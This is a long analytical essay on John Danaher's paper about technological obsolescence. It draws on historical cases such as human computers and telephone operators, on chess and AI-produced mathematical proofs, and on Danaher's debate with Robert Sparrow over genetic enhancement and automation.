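# John Danaher's "Technological Change and Human Obsolescence: An Axiological Analysis"

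## Human computers: what Danaher means by obsolescence

*Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* is a paper by John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway and writes on the philosophy of technology. It is a work of axiology, the study of value, which here means what makes a human life good or bad for the person living it. Danaher asks whether human life can keep its value if technology makes people obsolete. He argues that people could welcome obsolescence, provided they build a culture that embraces its advantages, whereas the few philosophers who had taken up the question mostly assumed it would be a harm. He wrote the paper in 2020 and published it in 2022 in the peer-reviewed journal *Techné* (volume 26, issue 1, pages 31–56).

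Danaher had already used the word in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, which defends a post-work society (one in which most people no longer need to do paid work) and opens with the statement that human obsolescence is "imminent". He admitted in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, an interview for the FUTURES Podcast, that the line was "a little bit of rhetorical hyperbole". He had meant that people are becoming less useful for making changes in the world, and he did not expect them to die out or become irrelevant. His plainest example was farming. More than half of workers in most European countries worked in farming a century ago, and fewer than one in twenty do now.

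An article he published the same year, on the "crisis of moral patiency", was gloomier. A moral agent acts and takes responsibility, while a moral patient is on the receiving end of what others do. Danaher feared that as machines did more, people would become passive recipients of the benefits. In the interview he illustrated the worry with the film *WALL-E*, whose human passengers sit in floating electronic chairs, eating and watching screens, while robots run the ship. Societies that prize agency and responsibility would lose a great deal in such a future. Danaher does not withdraw this worry in the later paper, but he lists the article among the negative treatments he now wants to balance. Writing of himself in the third person, he also concedes that he "never fully fleshes out what he means by obsolescence". His first task in the paper is to explain the term, which he does using the example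 of human computers, people who once did arithmetic for a living.

### The definition

Until about the end of the Second World War, a "computer" was usually a person. The Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the agency that later became NASA, set up its first pool of computers, five women, in 1935. In *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, McLennan and Gainer (2012) write that the women read pressure measurements off photographic film from wind tunnel tests, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk calculating machines, and plotted the results for the engineers. By 1946 Langley had trained about 400 women for this work. According to a 1942 laboratory report, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer working alone could finish in a day.

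Nearly 200 other women did similar work for the US Army, calculating the paths of shells and bombs. Light (1999), in *When Computers Were Women*, tells how engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first American electronic computer, to automate those calculations. In February 1946 the *New York Times* reported that ENIAC had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks. (Light points out that the 15 seconds leave out the time women spent setting the problem up on the machine.)

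The women could still calculate as well as they had the year before, but the machines raised the performance that laboratories could expect to a level no human could reach. Employers then had little reason to pay for the skill or to train anyone else in it. Danaher calls this a classic case of human obsolescence, which he defines as a mismatch between a person's internal capacities and the standards or goals that the surrounding society sets, such that the person is no longer useful or used.

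Inspecting a thing is therefore not enough to tell whether it is obsolete. Danaher gives the example of a thirty-year-old desktop computer. Its word processor may still work perfectly well, but the computer cannot run current software or connect properly to other devices, and newer models serve its owner's goals far better. Likewise, a person is obsolete for some purpose and in comparison with some alternative.

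Danaher offers two tests for obsolescence. A person may become obsolete by no longer being able to meet a standard or, on a looser test, by no longer being the most efficient means of meeting it. The two tests can give very different results, as they do for Langley. The agency acquired a large electronic computer in 1947, but Langley was still hiring people as computers twenty years later. Human calculators may have started becoming obsolete on the looser test as soon as a machine could beat them at some of their work. They did not become obsolete in the ordinary sense of "no longer useful or used" until decades later.

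The mismatch can arise in three ways. A person's capacities may decline through accident, illness or old age. The standards may change while the person stays the same; Danaher's example is a Catholic priest who becomes less socially useful as the Church loses influence. Or rivals, human or machine, may improve. Danaher attributes the human computers' obsolescence to improved rivals, though his description also involves changing standards, since the faster machines led employers to expect more. He allows that several mechanisms can combine in a single episode, as they probably did in this one.

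How much obsolescence harms a person depends on three further factors. The first is the pace of change, since people have a better chance of adjusting when change is slower. The second is the person's own adaptability, or whether they can retrain or find another calling. Danaher takes both from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who defines obsolescence differently. Danaher adds a third factor, which he suspects may matter most: society's ability to find other outlets for the capacities that a machine has made redundant.

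### Four forms, and a word that offends

Danaher then draws two distinctions, which combine to give four kinds of obsolescence. Obsolescence is actual if someone can show objectively that a person's capacities fall short, and perceived if the person or others believe they do. It is narrow if it concerns a few skills or activities, and general if it concerns a broad range of them or, at the extreme, all of them.

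The human computers suffered actual narrow obsolescence, because machines outdid them at one kind of task. When an employer wrongly assumes that a disabled applicant cannot do a particular job, the applicant's obsolescence is perceived and narrow. When a whole society assumes that its old people have nothing left to contribute, and they come to believe it, their obsolescence is perceived and general. Actual general obsolescence seems the worst kind, but Danaher doubts that technology could bring it about. He also concedes that neither distinction is sharp. The difference between narrow and general is a matter of degree, and what counts as an objective shortfall often depends on what people agree to count as one.

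Danaher refers repeatedly to old age and disability in this part of the paper, and he expects readers to take offence. He asks them to treat "obsolescence" as a value-neutral term that describes a mismatch without judging the person. He replies "I quite agree" to the objection that old and disabled people are not obsolescent. He compares his definition with social models of disability, which locate disability at least partly in how society is arranged and not wholly in the person's body. But he distinguishes the two ideas, because someone can be disabled without being obsolescent, or obsolescent without being disabled.

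Danaher has a better defence of the word "obsolete" than asking for neutrality, since a stipulation cannot easily stop the word being an insult in ordinary speech. He rejects the premise that a human life draws its worth from being useful, and without that premise, calling a person obsolete does not demean them. If a person and a standard fail to match, the standard may be at fault. The paper argues against the premise later, and the defence depends on that argument.

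### What became of the human computers

When Danaher introduces society's adaptability, he asks whether society found other jobs and outlets for the human computers once the machines arrived. He doesn't answer the question, but historians have enough material to answer it in part.

Many of the women at Langley moved to the new machines. Sara Bullock headed the computing group that programmed the electronic computer of 1947. Dorothy Vaughan, who managed the segregated section of Black women computers, risked losing her job as demand for hand calculation fell. According to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*, she joined the division that worked with electronic computers and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, spent five years computing and programming without promotion, then transferred to research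 on sonic booms, earned a doctorate and became an engineer. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, as Brynn Holland recounts for History.com, most of the male engineers distrusted the first IBM machines and dismissed programming as women's work. They handed the machines to the women, who became the laboratory's first programmers.

The army's computers had more mixed fortunes. Six of them learned to program ENIAC by studying its wiring diagrams. One, Betty Snyder, later programmed the UNIVAC computer and helped write the languages COBOL and FORTRAN. Many of the others went home when the war ended, according to the Society of Women Engineers' magazine. Light quotes a 1948 government bulletin reporting that women with mathematics degrees were mainly returning to teaching and to jobs with insurance and other business firms.

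Light also records that men returning from the war had taken most of the open computing jobs at the National Bureau of Standards by 1946, the year ENIAC made its public debut. The Bureau still needed people to compute by hand, but employers now preferred men for the job. So some of the women in Danaher's "classic example" of technologically induced obsolescence became obsolete through what he would call a shift in social standards, not because of better machines.

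So society did find outlets for some of the human computers, and a few of them did better than before. It is hard to say more. Some of the women's later careers are well known because they went well. None of these accounts follows the whole group, so a numerical answer has to come from another occupation.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when the American telephone company AT&T replaced its switchboard operators with dial telephones. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators in 1920. Turnover ran as high as 40 percent a year, so perhaps 15 percent of the women born around 1900 held the job at some point. Cities switched to dial one at a time, each in a few minutes after years of preparation. Lawrence, Massachusetts,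 switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

That staggered timing made the study possible. The two economists used company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeovers, and matched the dates to complete US census records from 1910 to 1940. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched, and the rest served as the comparison. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

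To find out what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace individual women from one census to the next, which is difficult because most of them changed their surnames when they married. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had built online, they linked about 27,000 operators to their census records ten years later. They then compared operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that had not, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

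Operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. Few women stayed in the job for ten years in any case, and the changeover reduced the share who did by about a third. Women who had been over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the changeover made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely. The economists also cite a government survey from the period that gives some idea of the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages.

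The young women who came of age after the changeover fared differently. The share of 16- to 25-year-olds working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job did not measurably change. Instead, they became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or took restaurant jobs, which paid less and drew more of the youngest. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed.

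The finding of no lost employment calls for some caution because the estimate, though close to zero, is imprecise. At the usual levels of statistical confidence, the data cannot quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs itself. The study also cannot rule out wage changes of up to 10 percent in either direction. The recovery also depended on circumstances, since young women's employment did fall after the changeover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. And the women in the study were nearly all white. AT&T refused to hire Black operators in this period, and many other employers also barred Black workers, so the other jobs the study records were not open to everyone.

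Judged by Danaher's three variables, society's adaptation to dial switching does not settle the matter, because society adapted mostly by finding work for people who had never been operators. These newcomers had no switchboard skills to lose, so they had not become obsolete in Danaher's sense. His question is about the women who had, and they bore much of the loss themselves. The older ones often stopped working. The economists add that dial switching, though unusually abrupt, affected a small share of all jobs compared with software, robots or AI. A displaced operator could at least look for work in an economy that dial switching had otherwise changed little.

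## Chess players: whether people can become obsolete in everything

The human computers and telephone operators each lost one kind of work, and at least some of them found another. Danaher then asks whether technology could make people obsolete in everything. He mostly thinks not, and his main example is chess. Machines have long played it better than any human, yet people still train hard, compete in tournaments and get a lot of satisfaction from the game.

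### Four verdicts

Danaher's two distinctions (actual or perceived, narrow or general) give four forms of obsolescence. For each one Danaher considers whether the idea makes sense and could come true:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | Plausible, with examples from history | Uncertain |
| **Perceived** | Plausible, with examples from history | Plausible and coherent |

Both narrow forms of obsolescence have already happened. Automation has made particular skills useless at work, and people have given up skills that still had some use.

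Danaher finds perceived-general obsolescence plausible because people who could still do plenty may fail to see it, or others may encourage them not to. His example is again old age. Citing Simone de Beauvoir among others, he writes that in Western societies even the families and friends of old people come to regard them as a burden on the young. This view can take hold without anyone losing an ability or any machine improving. Some people resist it, but he thinks it persists.

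Danaher doubts actual-general obsolescence for two reasons. First, people are adaptable and keep inventing things to do, so someone who loses every present purpose can find new ones. Second, people value some activities mainly for their own sake. An employer wants the output of work and will use a machine if it is cheaper or better, but a chess player wants to play and can still do so when machines are stronger. He thinks the same holds for friendship and family life.

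Danaher's verdict remains "uncertain" for three reasons. First, accident or severe disability can destroy almost all of a person's capacities, as in a persistent vegetative state, though such cases are rare and new technology does not cause them. Second, societies may adapt too slowly. Where culture and institutions revolve around paid work, people whom employers no longer need may have no other role in practice, even if they could fill one in principle. Marxists call such people "surplus populations". Third, even in an activity that people value for itself, a person can fall behind other participants.

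### Obsolete by what standard?

Danaher's verdict on actual-general obsolescence is inconsistent. In the abstract he calls it "not a coherent concept", in the table uncertain, and in the conclusion implausible outside special cases such as catastrophic injury. An incoherent concept could have no instances, yet he suggests that a patient in a vegetative state may be an instance of it.

One problem is that "general" obsolescence can mean obsolescence in a broad range of activities or in all of them. Obsolescence in all activities may be incoherent, if the concept does not apply to some of them, but obsolescence in a broad range is coherent. Danaher needs it to be, because he goes on to recommend welcoming it. His arguments best support the modest claim that technology is unlikely to make people obsolete in everything they do.

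Danaher also contradicts himself about chess. He writes that humans are "actually obsolete" at the game, and soon afterwards that the idea of obsolescence "simply makes no sense" for games. His definition removes the conflict, because it makes obsolescence relative to a standard. Humans are obsolete if the standard is winning against any opponent, but a stronger machine makes no difference if the standard is playing well among humans. Obsolescence still makes some sense by the human standard, since a grandmaster whose play declines with age can drop out of the top tournaments.

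The appeal to endless human purposes is weaker than it looks, because machines could be better at every one of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. The argument would work if people could always find some task that machines did worse, but that is a guess about the limits of machines. The chess argument starts from the premise that the machine is better, so progress in AI does not by itself refute it.

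The chess example may prove less than Danaher wants. He defined obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, and someone who plays chess every evening for pleasure is not useful to anyone, except perhaps an opponent who wants a game. The example therefore shows that a life can have value without usefulness, not that people would stay useful. Nearly everyone could still become obsolete across a very broad range of activities. This weakens his case against actual-general obsolescence but helps his larger case that obsolescence need not be a disaster.

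Friendship is slightly different, because people want a friend as a particular person, and a machine that gave better advice would not be that person. But much of what people do for those they love is practical help, which a machine might do better. In the essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might one day leave childcare to robots, which would never lose patience. Lederman replies that, for small needs at least, the value of people helping one another may outweigh their doing it less well than robots would.

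### Chess and Go since the machines won

World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, but Lederman writes that chess "has never been more popular". He compares it to athletics, noting that the Greeks still ran races long after domesticating the horse.

He gives no figures, and a game can draw more players while getting worse in some respects. Jason Polak, a reader who commented on Lederman's essay, argues that computers have made chess largely a matter of technical practice, so the world championship is less interesting. He sees this as a reason people have taken up Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. This is one reader's opinion, but it raises a possibility that Danaher overlooks, that a machine can change what playing is like without replacing the players.

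The Go champion Lee Sedol took his 2016 defeat by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo much harder. He later retired, explaining that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Lee could still have played superbly among humans, but he had cared about being the best there was, so it did not help him that humans could still meet some other standard. Lederman sympathises, but suspects that he and Lee hold values that a future culture will rightly revise.

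### Mathematics, where the answer matters too

Almost nothing outside chess depends on who finds the best move. Mathematics is a harder case for Danaher, because people enjoy searching for a proof but also want to know whether the theorem is true, which a machine can now determine.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers and was perhaps the most prestigious open problem in mathematics. Kit Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI system Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs.

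Jordana Cepelewicz's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects that if he proves a theorem, it will be "because I'm actually needed to prove it". This is very close to Danaher's definition of obsolescence.

Some of the pleasure survives. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *The future of the human mathematician*, describes the fun of staring into the distance with a stack of paper, or filling a blackboard with a colleague. Arpan Sadhukhan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), says he can enjoy discovering an idea that others already know. The happiness at risk is the "additional happiness" he feels when the idea seems to be new.

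Mathematics differs from chess here because a theorem can be new only once, whereas people can still enjoy a chess game after others have been played. Mathematicians knew this long before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never writing out the proof. He hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, then realised that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

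Lederman already had this worry about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, before the results of 2026. He reasons that if discovery is valuable in its own right, humanity would permanently lose something if machines made all the discoveries. But he concludes that being first is not what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved all those people. And some truths are good to understand even if someone else understood them first.

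Lederman also recalls William Shanks, effectively a human computer, who calculated π by hand to 707 places in 1873 and got nearly 200 wrong. Shanks then spent years on a table of reciprocals that a machine could produce in a day by the 1940s. Lederman is sad for Shanks but does not grieve for calculation by hand, though he expects to grieve for discovery, which he was brought up to prize.

Many mathematicians have likewise fallen back on understanding as their goal. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains that in the past they seldom had to choose between solving problems, understanding the world, training students and making beautiful things, because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Theorems were therefore a good enough measure of progress on all four, but AI can now produce theorems without the understanding, training or beauty that used to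 accompany them.

Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), on his blog Xena. When two mathematicians constructed an elliptic curve that set a record for a quantity called rank, they supplied a geometric explanation. The newer curves that beat the record came with only equations, and the mathematician Peter Scholze complained that "we didn't learn anything really". The Association for Human Mathematics makes a similar complaint in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its members argue that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided a century of work, and that the AI proof does not advance understanding in the same way.

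In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and make human understanding part of the definition of a proof. That definition is too convenient, because those 17 million lines settle whether the hypothesis is true, whatever people call them.

Cynics on social media accuse mathematicians of unfairly changing the criteria for success. Buzzard replies on Xena that experts have known for decades that the best results provide understanding as well as a theorem. Sarah Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, agrees that understanding is valuable but is amused by some of the recent converts to this view. She says that twenty years ago most mathematics departments shared G. H. Hardy's view that explaining mathematics is work for "second-rate minds".

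The accusation bears on Danaher as well, since his chess example relies on a standard that humans can still meet. Chess players had always measured themselves against one another, whereas some mathematicians, if Hart is right, adopted their new standard only after losing by the old one. The new standard may still be better, but people who adopt it because they lost by the old one may not find it very comforting.

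Others argue that mathematicians will stay useful. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to redirect the profession "rather than making mathematicians obsolete", leaving mathematicians to interpret AI's results and repair the existing literature. Tao wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first and more for explaining proofs, refereeing them and working them into textbooks. Unlike the chess argument, these hopes depend partly on what machines do badly, and Tao himself assumes that AI will get considerably better at exposition. But a community has not digested a proof until its members understand it, and no machine can understand it for them. That part of his argument would hold however much AI improved, though it again supports the value of mathematicians' work and not its usefulness.

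Obsolescence could also leave mathematicians without an income. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Kirwin Hampshire (2026), who calls himself an "embryonic" mathematician, is impatient with the suggestion that people can still write proofs for fun. He points out that universities pay mathematicians for theorems, and that he may have to find "some time for math in the evenings". Chess professionals can earn a living because audiences want to watch humans play. Polak doubts that this applies to intellectual work, because people want its product, whereas spectators want to see a human jump. Lederman answers that people might learn to value the work differently. They might, but Hampshire needs a job before then. His situation illustrates Danaher's own worry about societies that adapt too slowly.

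### A life made of games

Danaher had already extended the chess example to a whole life in *Automation and Utopia*. He starts from what he calls the "achievement gap". To achieve something, in his sense, a person must choose to bring about something objectively valuable and put real effort into it. If machines do all the work, people can no longer achieve anything through work, and they lose an important source of meaning even if a basic income keeps them comfortable.

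Danaher's preferred answer is a "utopia of games". Following the philosopher Bernard Suits, he thinks of games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People would devote themselves to activities whose stakes they knew were trivial. The games need not involve computers, so chess and sport would count. Lederman, who prefers the term "artificial projects", would include the race to the South Pole. Danaher admits that such activities contribute nothing of great value to the world, and that people would have to accept this. But they could still plan, decide, be creative, and practise virtues such as courage and fair play.

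The philosophers Knell and Rüther object that this fails by Danaher's own standard, though their criticism is of the book, not the later paper. If an achievement must produce something objectively valuable, and the games by definition do not, then the achievement gap remains. Players cannot find meaning in trying to produce something valuable either, because they know the game will not produce it. Games may help people to flourish, but Knell and Rüther treat flourishing and meaning as separate parts of a good life.

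Knell and Rüther illustrate the point with Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock up a mountain for ever. If the gods let the rock stay at the top after a million failures, he would have a reachable goal and a large artificial obstacle, as in a game. Knell and Rüther doubt that this would make his labour meaningful.

The Sisyphus example is weaker than the argument, because Sisyphus is serving a sentence, whereas Suits's players choose their obstacles, and rolling a rock takes little of the skill that makes chess worth playing. A mountaineer would be a fairer test. As Hart remarks, a helicopter gets to the top faster, but standing at the top isn't the goal. Many people would see some meaning in the climb. Danaher can agree with them only if he counts skilled activity as valuable in itself, or stops requiring achievements to produce something valuable. In the later paper he moves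 towards the first view, drawing on Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that practices have goods of their own.

Knell and Rüther's alternative would keep people useful for part of the week. They expect care, teaching and therapy to be hard to automate, because they assume machines will not develop consciousness or empathy. Governments could expand these professions and divide the work into small part-time jobs. In their free time, people could find meaning in understanding the science and art that others have produced, which takes more effort than the word "reception" suggests. Knell and Rüther concede that people with little interest in caring for others, or in science and art, would find less meaning in such a world.

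The part-time jobs depend on machines having some limit. Chess and understanding do not, but understanding does require something that people can understand. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes an evening his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent with an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of approximate computation. She had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and called its central construction "some alien craziness", but she still thought there might be another proof with a more natural construction.

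## Enhanced children and replaced drivers: Danaher's dispute with Robert Sparrow

The philosopher Robert Sparrow worries about a future in which each generation has better genes than the last, so older people fall behind younger ones. This differs from losing to a machine at chess, where the loser can still play other people. Danaher considers Sparrow's argument the most developed case against obsolescence and spends much of his paper answering it.

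### Yesterday's children

In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) imagines parents who use gene editing to raise their children's abilities above the normal human level. If the technology keeps improving, children conceived in 2035 will have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Because the editing has to happen in the embryo, nobody can update their genes later, so every enhanced child eventually becomes "yesterday's child", with enhancements inferior to those of younger children.

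Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, had already called the likely result an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the peak of their abilities relative to others. In the rat race, that peak would last two or three years, in their early twenties. They would work furiously while it lasted, then spend decades watching younger people overtake them. Some brain implants might have the same drawback, if they work only when fitted in early childhood. Free enhancement for everyone wouldn't solve the problem, because the state would have to enhance the whole population again every few years.

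All this depends on rapid progress. Sparrow assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available looks clunky within five years and embarrassing within ten. If improvement took decades, each generation would give way to the next about as gently as it does now. He grants the assumption because advocates of enhancement need it. Without rapid progress, he argues, there is little urgency in debating genetic enhancement. He doesn't predict such progress himself, and he stresses that scientists know too little about the genetics of traits such as intelligence to enhance them.

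Danaher finds five main harms in Sparrow's two papers:

1. Obsolescence would worsen the tendency of capitalist societies to value people for their productivity. Competition for jobs would grow, and each person would have less time in which to succeed.
2. People would regret not having waited for a better enhancement, as they do with phones, and would worry about losing their status to younger people.
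3. Some enhancements would make matters worse. Someone who lived to 1,000 might be obsolete for 950 of those years (the figures are Danaher's), and children might resent having been born too soon.
4. Comparison would spoil even the benefits that people want for their own sake. Someone might enjoy being better at Sudoku, but would know that others solved the puzzles faster.
5. Further enhancement or social reform could not easily repair the damage, because the wish to enhance people begins with the belief that they ought to be superseded.

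Danaher presents the fourth harm as a matter of self-esteem, which leaves out half of it. Sparrow concedes that people who truly don't care about status would escape status anxiety, but they would still have to compete for work with younger people, whatever their reasons for being enhanced. Danaher's remedy is to change what people value, but employers could still prefer younger applicants to someone who had changed their values completely.

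### People as products

Danaher's paper omits the argument that mattered most to Sparrow in 2019. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that genetic enhancement blurs the line between people, who are born, and products, which are made. Sparrow thinks obsolescence strengthens this objection. He argues that things become obsolete through progress, and progress requires a goal, so if each year's children count as better than last year's, human beings must have some goal that the enhancements advance. He expects designers to judge progress by fewer and fewer measures in practice, and people to lose their sense of how varied human purposes are and come to see themselves as manufactured things awaiting an improved version.

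In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, a 2019 commentary on Sparrow's article, Danaher accepts that people often promote enhancement to become more productive, but he denies that they have to. If an enhancement is anything that raises well-being beyond some threshold, parents could choose playfulness or mindfulness for their children. He mentions that some writers already count psychedelic drugs as enhancements, because the drugs can quiet anxious thoughts about the future. So one could welcome both enhancement and obsolescence.

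This shows that enhancement need not aim at productivity, but it does little to answer the worry that enhanced children would become outdated, as products do. If the genes for playfulness available in 2040 are better than those available in 2030, the older child is still outdated.

But Sparrow's argument also has a weak step. A longer life is useful for almost any purpose, so parents can want one for their child without deciding what human life is for. He also admits that people with obsolete genes would go on choosing their own ends. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about how people would come to think of themselves. The prediction may be right, but Sparrow has not shown that this outcome is inevitable, though he claims it is.

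### Replaced drivers

Danaher and Sparrow also disagree about what obsolescence is. Danaher thinks old age or cultural change can cause it, while Sparrow ties it to technological progress. Sparrow thinks cultural change makes things old-fashioned rather than obsolete. He also excludes ageing, because it is natural, fairly slow and the same for everyone.

Sparrow accepts that technology can make skills obsolete, but he thinks this is less serious than having obsolete genes. People can learn new skills, they remain up to date in other parts of their lives, and they seldom consider a skill as much a part of them as their genes.

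Danaher replies that the threat of obsolescence comes more from machines than from genetic enhancement. Human biology has changed little in 40,000 years, while machines have repeatedly made human skills redundant. For example, if autonomous vehicles turn out to be safer, cheaper and more efficient than human drivers (conditions he calls "big caveats"), employers would replace their drivers. Society might discourage human driving as it now discourages speeding, or even condemn it as it condemns drink-driving, and people might reproach themselves for driving. If the same happened across many activities, obsolescence would be widespread without any genetic enhancement.

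By late 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but people still did nearly all the world's driving. Many people in other occupations think they may be replaced. In a survey reported in *What is Work For?* (2026), 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

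Danaher is surely right that automation is the nearer threat. That doesn't refute Sparrow, because his argument is conditional and he could answer that a replaced driver has lost only a skill. But Sparrow's distinction between skills and genes becomes less reassuring as automation spreads, because retraining helps a driver only if machines won't soon take over the driver's next job too.

Danaher also objects that Sparrow never says which form of obsolescence he has in mind. If it is narrow, people can switch to another activity. It can't be actual and completely general, because people with outdated enhancements could still make friends, play games, and "drink and be merry". He concludes that Sparrow must mean something broad, perhaps close to perceived-general obsolescence. Since that depends largely on a society's ideology, Danaher would reform the ideology rather than try to stop the technology.

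This moves too quickly from "broad" to "perceived". The younger generations Sparrow describes really would be more capable, perhaps in ways their elders could never match, and the two might struggle to understand each other. In a passage on moral enhancement, Sparrow points out that adults can't enjoy a game of bridge if one of the players is a young child. People with newer enhancements might have similar reasons to leave those with older ones out of their games. The older generations could still play among themselves, as Danaher says, but they would live in a separate and less powerful part of society.

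### Losing to a machine

Danaher also thinks that people have less reason to be ashamed of losing to a machine than of losing to other people, because humans instinctively rank themselves against one another. He compares a factory closing because its product is obsolete with the same factory dismissing half its workers for supposed under-performance. Both would be tragic, but he expects the dismissals to breed resentment, whereas the closure might bring the workers together. He expects drivers displaced by autonomous vehicles to react more like the workers in the closed factory.

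The example changes too many things at once. When the factory closes, all the workers lose their jobs and nobody is blamed, whereas the dismissals single out half the workers and blame them. No machine replaces anyone in either case. Competition from a firm with better workers could close a whole factory, and a robot could replace only a factory's slowest workers. The example is therefore more informative about being singled out than about losing to a machine.

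Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, compared reactions to workers being replaced by other people and by robots. They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic experiment, in which participants read about a firm that could cut costs by replacing its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine the choice as an observer or as an employee about to lose their job.

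Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67 percent of observers preferred human replacements to robots, but only 40 percent did when they imagined losing their own job. People felt that a robot threatened their self-worth less than a human replacement did, apparently because they compare themselves less with machines. The threat was also smaller when the new employee relied on AI.

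This supports Danaher so far, but the participants also saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. One of the researchers, in remarks published by the Rotterdam School of Management, explained that people realise a robot's advantage may be permanent. Losing to a machine may therefore hurt people's pride less but worry them more about earning a living.

These results come from a single team and mostly concern reactions to imagined events, and independent replications are hard to find. They also concern what people feel, while Danaher's main claim is that shame is less *justified* when the cause is beyond a person's control. He is right about the driver, but Sparrow's enhanced child did not choose to be conceived in 2030 either, so if being blameless removes the grounds for shame, it does so for both of them.

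Evidence for the contrast between closures and dismissals comes from real job losses. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (Song, 2018) used American surveys covering jobs lost between 2007 and 2011. Men who had been laid off rated their lives lower than men who had kept their jobs, but men whose plants had closed did not. Among women, the cause made no such difference. The paper also cites research by Brand and colleagues on older workers, in which men became more depressed after layoffs but not after closures, while women showed the reverse pattern.

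Danaher's prediction thus fits the men better than the women, but shame may not explain the men's results. Gibbons and Katz, whom Song cites, found that laid-off men stayed unemployed longer and earned less afterwards than men whose plants had closed. They reasoned that employers took a layoff as a sign of low ability. Song's comparison is also small, since only 178 of the men who had lost jobs rated their lives.

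A shared loss may not bring people together. *Health and mass unemployment events* draws on interviews about closures in several countries. One person spoke of "the heart ripped out of the community" after steel job losses in Wales. Another, who lived through the Nokia and Microsoft closures in Finland, said that people stay at home and start to think they are the only one unemployed. In *I used to be as fit as a linnet*, a man from a former mining area in north-east England recalls that miners left to find work elsewhere and that he had not seen five of his cousins since 1962.

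*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared American manufacturing counties where car plants closed with counties where they stayed open. Opioid overdose deaths among working-age adults rose more where plants had closed.

The workplace had held many of these communities together, so its closure removed what Danaher's solidarity would need, though none of this shows that closures divide people more than selective dismissals do. Sparrow is more pessimistic about whole societies, writing that recent technological advances have come with "a decline in social solidarity" and with cuts to welfare programmes. He doesn't show that technology caused the decline, but the coincidence is a reason not to assume that solidarity will develop by itself.

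### Three remedies

Sparrow sees the enhanced rat race as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off. Parents would have good reason to enhance their child if other parents were doing so, even if all of them would prefer that the option did not exist. He therefore suggests that societies might prohibit enhancements that people cannot update. He thinks this is feasible because governments already decide which research to fund, restrict experiments on embryos, and license the professionals who would carry out the procedures.

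Danaher agrees about the collective action problem but thinks regulators are caught in it too. Companies automate to gain an advantage over their rivals, and governments encourage them because they want economic growth. This is a better objection to restricting automation than to restricting embryo editing, which is Sparrow's main concern. A country that banned enhanced babies would not notice any economic disadvantage until the enhanced babies elsewhere grew up, whereas a company that refuses to automate may lose customers within months.

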